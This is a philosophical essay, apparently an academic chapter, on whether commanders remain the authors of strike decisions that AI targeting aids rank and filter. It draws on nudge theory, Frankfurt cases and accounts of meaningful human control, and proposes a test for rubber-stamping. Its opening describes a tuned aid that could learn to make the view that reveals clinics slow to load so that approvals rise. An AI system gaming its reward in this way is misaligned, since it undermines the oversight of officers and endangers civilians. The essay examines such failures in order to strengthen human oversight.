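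The tuned aid can adapt in the same way without intending anything. If officers start asking for a wide view of every warehouse, they notice more clinics and approvals fall. The next round of tuning will then favour whatever restores the approvals, perhaps a layout in which the wide view takes eight seconds to load. The superior intended his quota to increase approvals, but he may set it once and never revisit it. An officer who learns to discount it is then permanently free of its influence.

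An investigator who wants to know how far an aid undermined an officer's judgment should therefore ask both what the software was rewarded for and what anyone meant it to do. If the contractor had rewarded displays for helping officers spot clinics in test dossiers, the same trial and error would have tended to put the clinic back into the photograph.

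## Whether disclosing the ranking logic restores authorship

An officer who doesn't know how a targeting aid ranked the strikes on her list cannot account for the ranking when she judges them, so the obvious remedy is to tell her. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, holds that the analyst and the commander must both understand how and why the model produced a target and how certain it was. Reported practice has fallen short of that. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts, and several officers had long worried that the machine-learning technology hid underlying flaws.

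The case for disclosing the ranking logic depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that people can resist an influence once they know about it, and that they cannot resist it otherwise.

### What the commander could learn about her list

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, divide the facts about a nudge into three kinds. Environmental facts describe the setting, such as healthy food at eye level. Effect facts describe how the setting influences choices. Nudger facts are that someone arranged the setting, knew its effect and wanted to produce it.

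Because a targeting aid also removes most of the candidates, disclosure in targeting has to cover a fourth kind, which we can call filter facts. For the commander's twelve nominations, the four might look like this:

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Environmental | The aid lists sites by score, and the score estimates how likely a site is to be military |
| Effect | 85 per cent of officers approve a close-call site at the top of the list, and 70 per cent at the bottom |
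| Nudger | The contractor chose this order because trials showed that it raised approvals |
| Filter | The aid screened 400 sites and dropped the 388 that scored below 60 |

If an aid tunes its own display, there may be no facts about a nudger to disclose, since nobody chose the close-up of the Mill Road warehouse knowing what effect it would have. The nearest equivalent is what the contractor rewarded the software for.

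Facts about the filter can be useful even in summary. RUSI points out that a high threshold for identifying targets lowers the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. A commander who knows the cut-off therefore knows something about how cautiously her list was compiled, but she still doesn't know what was among the 388.

Disclosure can also be general or specific. Hausman and Welch want governments to inform people of efforts to exploit their "decision-making foibles", and a training lecture on ranked lists might satisfy that. The philosopher Luc Bovens asks for more. He wants a watchful person to be able to recognise each particular interference. A lecture last spring would not meet his standard, especially if the aid's display has changed since then.

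### Four senses of transparency

People who call for transparency also disagree about what would count as achieving it. De Marco and Douglas distinguish four senses:

- Hypothetical disclosure: the nudger is able or willing to defend the policy openly, which would involve revealing the facts.
- Actual disclosure: the nudger informs the public, or some part of it.
- Hypothetical awareness: the person facing the nudge could easily become aware of the facts, at least if she were watchful.
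- Actual awareness: she is aware of them.

Thaler and Sunstein propose a hypothetical form of disclosure. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government should not select a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. An armed force could meet this standard while its officers knew nothing about how the aid works. Even if it actually disclosed the logic, by sending a 300-page manual to a committee of legislators, the officers might learn nothing from it.

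A button marked "how this list was made" would give the commander hypothetical awareness, provided she has time to press it and read the explanation, which she may not with 90 seconds for each site. An experienced officer may also gain actual awareness without disclosure, by working out that the newest sites always come first.

Authorship depends on the commander's own awareness, so disclosing the ranking logic helps only if the disclosure reaches her. The manual may still help legislators hold someone to account even if she has not read it.

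### Jacob and the unhealthy snacks

The usual case for transparency runs through resistibility. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct it as follows:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. She can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

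Most writers hold a weaker version of step 1, that being hard to resist counts strongly against a nudge but doesn't settle the matter. Step 3 is close to a tautology if "transparent" means hypothetical awareness. It is false if the word means actual awareness, since people don't always notice what they are able to notice. It is also false if the word means disclosure, because well-informed people sometimes spot nudges nobody told them about.

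De Marco and Douglas mainly object to step 2, which Saghai's conditions for easy resistance also imply. In their example, Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria, so he has the snacks placed at eye level without telling the staff. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks past the snacks and takes something healthier. He doesn't know that placement affects what people buy, and he might not easily have found out, but he still resists the nudge with little trouble.

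A critic could say that Jacob resisted nothing, because the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas then introduce Liliana, a colleague on a diet. The placement does tempt her, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and doesn't take the snack. In another version, she pictures the chocolate pudding as mud, and the temptation fades. She knows no more about Giovanni's scheme than Jacob does.

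De Marco and Douglas propose that a person resists a nudge if she is exposed to it and intentionally acts contrary to what it is meant to make her do, even if she does not know it is there. Another critic might insist that she must intend to go against the nudge, and so must know about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistibility would then be morally unimportant. Suppose a cafeteria puts salad at eye level, and a diner who knows nothing about nudges easily takes her usual pudding. By the critic's definition she could not easily have resisted, so if resistibility mattered morally, there would be a strong reason against putting the salad there, which is hard to believe.

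The same can happen in targeting. Suppose an officer has spent ten years checking every photograph for clinics first. The aid lists the newest sites first, which puts Mill Road at the top, and she rejects it because she sees the clinic. She has never heard that position affects approvals. The rejection is still her own, and teaching her about ranking would not have made it more so.

But Jacob can see which snacks are unhealthy. If the photograph of Mill Road cuts off the clinic, the officer's ten-year habit can't protect her, because nothing on the screen triggers it. Nor can it help her if a filter dropped a better target. An officer with settled priorities and good evidence may therefore not be harmed by not knowing how the list was sorted, but an undisclosed crop or filter deprives her of evidence she needs to apply those priorities. If a screen has room for only one disclosure, "this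 image omits the buildings to the east" would do more for her authorship than an explanation of how the aid sorted the list.

De Marco and Douglas limit their conclusion to individual nudges aimed at individual people, and they leave open whether there are other reasons for transparency. They suspect that their argument also counts against the view that hidden nudges always diminish autonomy.

### Knowing about an influence and still being moved

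Disclosure might also fail by leaving a commander informed but still influenced by the ranking. De Marco and Douglas report that research has often found that nudges work just as well when people know their effect and purpose. They call this research limited and inconclusive, and think it applies at best to some types of nudge.

If disclosure leaves the effect unchanged, people may be unable to resist the influence, or they may have considered it and decided to go along. De Marco and Douglas give an example in which the second explanation seems likely. An employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them that it did so to increase their savings. Some employees think harder about the scheme and find that it suits them. Others take the announcement as a recommendation from someone who knows more about pensions than they do. The disclosure makes both groups less likely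 to opt out.

De Marco and Douglas count this as a case in which transparency makes a nudge harder to resist. But the disclosure also strengthens authorship, at least for the employees who thought harder. They are more firmly attached to the scheme because they have examined the reasons for it, so their enrolment is more their own decision than before. How much a disclosure weakens a nudge is therefore a poor measure of how much it strengthens authorship.

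The earlier hypothetical experiment makes it easier to choose between the two explanations. If a researcher told the officers that being ranked at the top raised approval from 70 to 85 per cent, and the gap stayed at 15 points, they could not defend the gap as trust in a recommendation, because they all saw the same score. They would know about the influence and still give weight to rank position, which was not evidence.

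An officer who wants to correct for the effect can't tell by introspection whether it decided her own approval. Of every 85 officers who approved the site at the top, 15 did so because of its position, so the chance that she is one of the 15 is about 18 per cent. If she becomes stricter with every site near the top, she will also reject some that she would rightly have approved. A general warning gives her a reason to doubt her verdict but no way to check it. She could check it if the aid let her hide the rank and look at the site again in a different position on the list.

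Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found a related pattern with much lower stakes. People who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations about user-interface settings when the agent varied how it presented them. A follow-up survey suggested that accepting them was a conscious choice. Both findings can be true, since someone may choose consciously without realising that the varied presentation made her more likely to accept.

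### Two experiments with Israeli military personnel

The most direct evidence on disclosure in targeting comes from *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July 2026. In it, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting aid's interface and functions and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

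The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to test two predictions by having participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. Participants might defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, which psychologists call automation bias. Or they might prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors. This reluctance to rely on a machine is known as algorithmic aversion.

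*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the expected harm to civilians and their property was high. The results favoured aversion to the software, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the two groups disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

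A reader who commented on Schneier's post wrote that the paper's second experiment showed participants three points of source data behind each recommendation, and that approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Vengefulness is a troubling influence on authorship because it is not evidence about the building, and disclosing how the aid ranks sites would not reduce it.

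These experiments are evidence against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They also show that knowing the intelligence came from software can change officers' decisions about strikes. If officers are more cautious about a machine's nominations when many civilians are at risk, a report that omits its source, like those that reportedly reached Israel's leaders, removes a reason for caution that they would have acted on.

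But officers can trust a machine less than an analyst without judging the nominations of either. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of nominations from analysts and 65 per cent from an aid, and barely look at the evidence in either case. They would show algorithmic aversion but would still be ratifying most of what they approved. To find out whether they judged the strikes, a researcher would have to keep the source the same and change the evidence, as in the earlier test with the added clinic. The larger gap in high-harm cases suggests that participants noticed the harm, but it doesn't establish that they gave it the right weight.

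The findings also seem at odds with reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Even with a replica of the screen, an experiment can't easily reproduce months of familiarity with an aid or a superior who counts targets. Officers who distrust a machine in a study might still approve its nominations quickly in a war, because their headquarters pressures them to.

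### What an explanation has to explain

*Black Box Warfare* concludes in its abstract that "explainable AI" features, which show users the basis for a recommendation, reduce aversion and promote more thoughtful evaluation. The disappearance of the gap is better evidence of reduced aversion than of more thoughtful evaluation. Officers who treat the machine and the analyst alike may have become better at telling good nominations from bad ones, or they may only have become more comfortable with the machine.

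In an invented example, officers who receive no explanation approve 60 of 100 sound nominations and 30 of 100 unsound ones. One style of explanation changes these figures to 80 and 20, and another changes them to 80 and 50. Total approvals rise from 90 to 100 with the first style and to 130 with the second. The first style helps officers tell sound nominations from unsound ones. The second makes them more willing to approve both kinds, yet it would score higher in a trial that counted only approvals.

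Hood found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when they worked with AI agents that gave more explainable recommendations, which is some reason for optimism. But the same study found that self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so an accurate explanation may help least when an officer is most confident.

The content of the explanation also matters. "This site ranks third because its score is 91" explains the site's position on the list. "Two men carried a launcher into the yard on Tuesday, and this is the footage" gives the commander a reason for the strike, which she can doubt or weigh against the clinic. The source data in the second experiment were apparently more like the footage than the score. A commander could understand the ranking formula perfectly and know nothing about the yard, so disclosing the formula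 can at most tell her how far to trust the aid.

People seem to rely less on an aid when they have evidence of their own. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because the participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. It warns against concluding that such aids will have no effect in real battles. A commander at a screen far from the target cannot perceive the site directly, so the underlying footage and reports matter more to her. RUSI also recommends corroborating a nomination with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent. A second source gives her something to compare with the aid's account, which an explanation from the aid cannot do.

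### Criteria that become norms

Disclosing how an algorithm works might make people less critical of it. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) reconstructs an argument by Wang about the FICO credit score, which more than 90 per cent of US lenders use. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score, and that paying bills on time improves it. Wang argues that borrowers gradually come to see the criteria as natural and necessary. They then try to become the kind of customer the score rewards and stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from these disciplined customers, and Wang concludes that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities where power is unequal.

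Klenk shares Wang's worry but rejects Wang's explanation. Following norms is an ordinary human capacity, and if it counts as a vulnerability, it is unclear why sociability doesn't. Accepting a norm uncritically can also lead a person to believe falsehoods whether or not anyone has power over her, so unequal power cannot be the explanation. Wang also borrows the idea of exploited vulnerabilities from Susser and his co-authors, who hold that manipulation must be hidden, which is hard to reconcile with open disclosure.

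Klenk's own explanation applies the indifference view, on which disclosure becomes manipulative when the discloser doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the recipient. A lender that published its criteria only to produce more profitable customers would be manipulative in this sense, even if everything it published was true.

In targeting, the criteria might include frequent changes of address, which Lavender reportedly counts towards a person's risk score. An officer who learns of this criterion can object that a man who keeps moving may be fleeing an army's bombs rather than hiding from it, which she could not have done when she saw only the score. But after a month she may think of frequent moves as part of being a militant. She would then be asking whether the man meets the criteria, which the aid has already determined, instead of whether he is a fighter. Unlike Wang's borrowers,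 who are themselves harmed by the norms they absorb, she would be harming the people on the list.

Accepting something without reflection is not always bad. Klenk notes that Franke, replying to Wang, cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead on the value of doing more things without thinking about them. But Klenk's argument depends only on the premise that reflection is valuable in some contexts, and a decision to kill someone is surely one of them.

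A contractor might add a panel headed "why this site" after trials show that it raises approvals. By Klenk's standard, the panel is manipulative if raising approvals is the contractor's only reason for including it. It might still help the commander, as sharp footage did in the earlier example. For Mill Road, the panel could truthfully list the lorries in the yard, the aerial on the roof and the intercepted call. It would not mention the clinic next door, because the score measures only how likely a site is to be military, so the commander could fully understand the ranking without learning that the clinic is there.

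## Whether the commander must have been able to choose otherwise

When an armed force says that a human makes the final decision, it partly means that she could have refused. The commander who approves a strike on Mill Road has a "reject" button, which seems to make the decision hers. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted differently. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false.

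### Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so badly that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible. But he might take the threat seriously, be ready to give in to it, and still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks he is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

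A critic can answer that this Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide as Black wishes. But Jones decides on that action by himself, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be strange to excuse him because of Black, since everything would have happened the same way without Black.

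Frankfurt accepts that inability can excuse someone. He proposes that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise".

### A headset that never switches on

A targeting version of the example needs care. If the aid recorded an approval whichever button the commander pressed, she could not have prevented the strike, but she could still have decided to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) makes a similar point about John Locke's example of a man who gladly stays in a room he doesn't know is locked. He can't leave, but he could have decided to try.

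The block must therefore act on the decision itself. In a variation on the earlier example, the headset monitors the commander's brain and would give her an irresistible urge to approve if she were about to reject. She studies the footage of Mill Road and finds a rocket launcher in the yard. She considers the clinic next door, concludes that a small bomb at night would spare it, and approves, so the headset never intervenes. Frankfurt notes that a machine could replace Black, so the example has the same structure as his.

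Her approval seems as much her own as it would have been without the headset. If anything, this is clearer for authorship than for responsibility, because the headset contributed nothing to her judgment of the reasons. The people in the clinic could still object to the headset, because they need a commander who is able to refuse, and she could not have saved them even if she had judged the strike wrong.

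The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several objections to cases like this. One is that the commander did have an alternative, because she could have failed to approve on her own, in which case the headset would have made her approve. Defenders of Frankfurt reply that this "flicker of freedom" is too slight to explain her responsibility, because the approval would then be something that happens to her.

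A more serious objection is that the headset could predict her decision only from some earlier sign, such as a pattern of brain activity. If the sign guarantees her decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that she is responsible. If it doesn't, she could still have decided to reject. Derk Pereboom answers with the example of Joe, who is considering cheating on his taxes and could change his mind only if a moral reason occurred to him with enough force. A device would intervene if one did, but none does. Nothing determined his choice to cheat, yet he could not have chosen otherwise.

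Joe's case is stronger evidence about blame than about authorship. A commander in his position would approve the strike without feeling the force of the reasons against it. That would be a defect in her judgment even if nobody had installed a device.

Other critics keep the principle but reinterpret "could". A driver without a car can still drive in the sense that he has the skill, and the commander in the headset still has the general ability to reject a bad nomination. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism but thinks Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind about the principle. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. With most targeting aids, the commander meets the principle anyway, because she really can press "reject".

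### Why a ranked list is different

Frankfurt's argument depends on the block playing no part in what Jones does. The arrangement of a list, by contrast, can affect the commander's choice as soon as she looks at the screen. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, 15 of every 100 officers approved a close-call dossier only because it was at the top. Its position did not affect the other 85 officers' decisions, just as Black did not affect what Jones did.

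The filter that dropped 388 sites also acted before the commander began, regardless of what she was inclined to choose. If she would have approved the same weapons store from the full set, the filter made no difference to that approval. But if she would have preferred a bridge among the dropped sites, the filter is part of the reason she bombed the store.

Unlike the commander with the headset, who can't refuse but approves on her own judgment, a commander with an ordinary list can refuse any site but may be among the 15 who approve one because it came first. Frankfurt's revised principle would not excuse her, since she didn't approve only because she had no alternative. But the fact that she could have rejected the site is little evidence of why she approved it.

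### Fischer and Ravizza on control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility on Frankfurt's idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains the central distinction with a car that has a hidden steering fault and would go right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. The driver turns right, and the car responds normally. He has "guidance control" because he steers the car to the right himself, but he lacks "regulative control", the power to make it go anywhere else. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

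A person has guidance control of an action if the action comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming urge. We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by holding that kind of process fixed and asking what the person would have done if her reasons had been different.

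Fischer and Ravizza distinguish a commander's receptivity to reasons, which is recognising them, from her reactivity, which is acting on them. They demand more receptivity than reactivity. She must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, so if she sees that 50 pupils in a school count against a strike, she should see that 500 do too. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

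Alfred Mele objects that this requirement is too weak. His character Fred is so afraid of leaving home that he hasn't gone out for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but add that he need not be to blame for it. They also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to others.

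An officer could resemble Fred. She recognises that clinics, schools and crowded markets count against a strike, but she is so anxious to please her superior that she would reject a nomination only if the target were her own base. She meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition. It may be right to hold her responsible on that basis, but her approvals involve almost no judgment about the sites. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) extends the theory to allow for degrees, which suits authorship better. We can then ask how many of the reasons that should stop her would do so, and how reliably.

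### Whether the screen is part of her mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own. They illustrate this with Mary, a strong supporter of abortion rights, whose preferences a surgeon secretly changes so that she opposes abortion. Her new preferences respond to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza deny that she is responsible for acting on them until she takes responsibility for the mechanism behind them. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarise the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a person who takes responsibility sees, based on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may respond to her morally because of those effects.

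The mechanism behind the commander's decision might be only her own deliberation, or it might include the aid and its screen. The difference matters if the picture of Mill Road cuts off the clinic. Her deliberation may respond very well to reasons, since she would have rejected the site if she had seen the clinic. But if the mechanism includes the aid, it doesn't respond to this reason at all, because the clinic changes neither the picture nor the verdict.

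Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not determine which description to use. They admit that they have no well-developed theory of what separates one mechanism from another and rely on what seems natural. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the wider view. Drawing on theories in which tools are part of human thinking, they include the interface in the system that must respond to reasons.

They also list "strong nudging", along with brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, among the influences that give a person reason not to regard a mechanism as her own. But they say that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. This may not extend to a commander who knowingly relies on an aid. The person tossing the coin knows that it is random, but if the aid retuned its display overnight, the commander may not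 know what she is relying on. Her acceptance of the mechanism would then lack the right evidence.

Each description is useful for a different question about authorship. The commander's own deliberation determines whether she judged the site the screen showed her, but whether her verdict would have changed with the facts on the ground depends on the combined mechanism.

### The bridge she never saw

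The commander bombs the weapons store, and the blast injures people at a market across the road. Bombing a bridge, an option the decision aid had left out, would have served the same military purpose at less risk. Whether she is responsible for not choosing it depends on what responsibility for an omission requires.

Fischer discusses two versions of a story about John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to bother helping:

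- Sharks: unknown to John, sharks between him and the child would have eaten him if he had tried.
- Sloth: there are no sharks, but if John had even considered a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him. The thought never occurs to him, so the desire never arises.

Fischer holds that John is responsible for failing to save the child in Frankfurt's version of Sloth but not in Sharks, where he may still be responsible for not trying. John could not have saved the child in either case, so Fischer explains the difference with a two-stage test. First, John's failure to swim must come from his own reasons-responsive mechanism. Second, it must be true that the child would have survived if he had swum. Sharks fails the second stage, while Sloth passes both because the irresistible desire played no part in what John actually did.

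If the aid permanently deletes the sites it drops, the commander's case is like Sharks. Asking for more options would not have brought back the bridge, so she isn't responsible for failing to choose it, though she may be responsible for not asking. If a "show all" button would have displayed the bridge, she passes the second stage. But the button might be of little practical use, because reviewing all 388 dropped sites at 90 seconds each would take her 9.7 hours.

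She also differs from John, who saw the child, because she doesn't know about the bridge. She is more like Sam in an example by the philosopher Randolph Clarke. Sam promises to look after a child and then forgets. He never decides to stay away, but Clarke holds him responsible because he is responsible for forgetting. Similarly, the commander may be responsible for overlooking the bridge if her duties include asking what the aid left out. Even then, she is not the author of a decision against the bridge, because she never made one.

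Philip Swenson, in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, challenges the line between Sharks and Sloth with an intermediate case called Penned-in Sharks, in which the sharks are in a pen and somebody would release them if John entered the water. The argument runs:

1. In Sharks, John is not responsible for failing to save the child.
2. If he is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks.
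3. If he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks, he is not responsible in Sloth.
4. So he is not responsible in Sloth.

In a similar version of the commander's case, the archive of dropped sites is open, but an administrator would have locked it as soon as she asked to see it. Her responsibility for missing the bridge doesn't seem to depend on whether he had already locked the archive or was only ready to. Yet Fischer's formula seems to make it depend on this, because it sets aside interventions that never happened. This is a reason to be cautious about using Fischer's test to decide what she is responsible for missing. This problem doesn't affect the conclusion about authorship, because she makes no decision about the bridge in either case.

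### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One of these, "tracking," requires the whole decision-making system, including its people and software, to respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. A method for detecting children at a target would track their presence if it would report children if, and only if, they were there.

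A system can give the right answers without tracking the right feature. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An aid could learn to recognise weapons stores by their remote locations and then mislabel a remote farm as a weapons store.

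"Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn of a gap where no one person understands both. Programmers may know a system's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate the system. The reported findings about Minab suggest a similar gap, since some Central Command staff relied on Maven to catch outdated information and Palantir denied that this was its responsibility.

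A system could meet both conditions even if the commander contributed nothing. The reasons it tracks can be those of designers or policy-makers, and the person with the necessary understanding can be an engineer. If lawyers write good rules about clinics and an engineer builds them into the aid, the system may be under meaningful human control even when the commander just approves whatever it nominates.

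*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track. One proposal is to track the reasons people really have, not merely the considerations that happen to move them. But the reason not to bomb a clinic may apply equally to everyone. An aid that tracks it might make better nominations, but this would not make the decision the commander's in particular. We have to test her own responses to find out whether she is the author.

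### A test for ratification

Frankfurt's example suggests asking whether an influence made any difference to the choice, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests asking whether the person would have responded to a reason against it. Together they give a test with two trials:

1. Change a decisive fact and hold the display fixed. The dossier now includes a photograph of children in the yard, but the site keeps its rank, label, score and time limit.
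2. Change the display and hold the facts fixed. The site moves from the top of the list to the bottom, or gets a different label with the same meaning, while the dossier and score stay the same.

A decisive fact is one that should lead any competent officer to reject the site. The change in the display must carry no information about the site, because an officer may reasonably respond to a rank or label that is evidence. An officer who judges the strikes should change many verdicts in the first trial, which introduces decisive facts, and few in the second, which changes only the display.

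Suppose two officers each review 100 dossiers under each condition:

| | Approvals with original dossiers and display | Approvals with the decisive fact added | Approvals with only the display changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 90 | 15 | 85 |
| Officer B | 90 | 85 | 50 |

The officers have the same approval rate under the original conditions. The presence of children reduces A's approvals by 75 percentage points but B's by only 5, and B still approves 85 strikes on yards with children in them. The change in display reduces A's approvals by 5 points and B's by 40. Officer A is mostly responding to what is at the site, while Officer B is mostly responding to how the aid presents it.

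Both trials are necessary. An officer who approves everything without reading it would show no effect from the display, so the second trial alone would make him look independent. The first trial would show that he isn't judging the sites, because the children don't change his verdicts either. Another officer might respond strongly to both the children and the display. He is judging the sites, but the display changes many of his closer decisions.

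A high approval rate does not by itself show whether an officer is judging an aid's nominations or merely ratifying them. If 95 of every 100 nominations are sound, a perfect reviewer approves only those 95. A careless officer who rejects five at random also approves 95, including, on average, 4.75 of the five unsound ones. At the error rate of roughly 10 per cent reported for Lavender, a perfect reviewer would have approved about 90 per cent of its targets. The reported 20-second reviews are therefore better evidence of ratification than a high approval rate would be.

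*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports an experiment close to the second trial. Participants distinguished enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, then received a robot's advice and made a final choice. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices were right about half the time after the robot gave unreliable advice, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Interviews and surveys indicated that they took the task seriously. The images had not changed, so the advice explains the drop. However, the experiment does not test display alone, because a participant who believed the robot was competent could reasonably treat its advice as evidence.

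### Limits of the test

With 100 dossiers in each condition, an officer whose real approval rate never changed would still show a gap of five points or more by chance about three times in ten. The test can clearly separate A from B, but it can't show that the display had any effect on A. There is also no obvious number of points at which an officer stops judging and starts ratifying.

Someone has to choose the decisive fact, and so decide what ought to stop a strike. An officer may reject every site with children in the yard and never consider families living above a command post. She could also pass the test by following a simple rule, such as "reject if there are children", without weighing anything. Testers can make this less likely by varying the facts, including some that count against a strike but are not decisive.

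The first trial also puts the decisive fact in the dossier, so it does not test the effect of facts that the aid leaves out. A third trial could add the children to the raw images and let the aid build the screen as usual. If the aid's close-ups showed the children in only 40 per cent of cases, officer A would approve about 60 of 100 sites (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 90). Her approvals would fall by 30 points instead of 75, although her judgment had not changed.

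Testing is harder to arrange than a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which concerns the EU's AI Act, distinguishes experiments on whether oversight works from a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has a stop button and knows about her tendency to trust the software too much. Officer B could satisfy every item on such a list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases known to be wrong, and it warns that people who must approve too many decisions start to rubber-stamp them. Officers should therefore take the test at the pace of real operations. Officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully, but hiding false nominations among real ones would risk an actual strike on a false one.

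Even a well-run test measures an officer's tendencies and not the thinking behind a particular approval. Officer B may have studied one site with great care. Officer A approved 15 dossiers with children in the yard, and an investigator would not be able to tell from her overall record whether she had read the one in question.

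## How wide a range of options the commander needs

An officer could pass both trials of the ratification test without ever considering whether to wait a day, because she has the same two buttons throughout. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz treats the range of a person's options as part of autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as in part the author of her own life. She sets and pursues her own goals, though luck and other people also shape what happens to her.

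*The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the three conditions that Raz thinks autonomy requires: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities include enough rationality to form goals and work out how to reach them. Independence means that other people do not coerce or manipulate the person. *The Place of Autonomy in Joseph Raz’s Liberal perfectionism* (Holtzapffel, 2020) explains that none of the conditions is enough without the other two. A clear-headed person whom nobody manipulates can therefore still lack autonomy because she has too little to choose from.

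### The pit and the island

Raz illustrates the options condition with two invented cases, retold in Polanowska-Sygulska's *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (2025). In the first, a man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has what he needs to survive, but his only choices are trivial and short-term, such as whether to scratch the left or the right side of his nose. In the second, a ferocious beast hunts a woman on a desert island. She must put all her strength and intelligence into staying alive and has no chance to pursue anything else.

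Giving the man twenty places to scratch would not help him, because his options would still lack variety. Holtzapffel reads Raz as requiring a mix of short-term, long-term and intermediate choices. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that the quality of the options matters as well. They must seem worthwhile to the person choosing, and it also matters whether they are. Some added options make a set worse, because they tempt people away from their own plans.

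A commander can be in a position like the man's even when her screen shows many options. Suppose the aid offers her six aim points for the Mill Road warehouse, two sizes of bomb and five directions of approach. That makes 60 ways to strike it. The differences between them matter, since the smaller bomb might spare the clinic next door, but the aid doesn't offer her the option of not striking.

### From a whole life to one decision

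Raz's condition applies to a whole life, so a short period with few options doesn't take away a person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that autonomy can also concern a single matter, so an addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but not about cigarettes. But this doesn't show that a single decision needs a range of options. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, philosophers disagree about whether autonomy requires favourable outside conditions at all.

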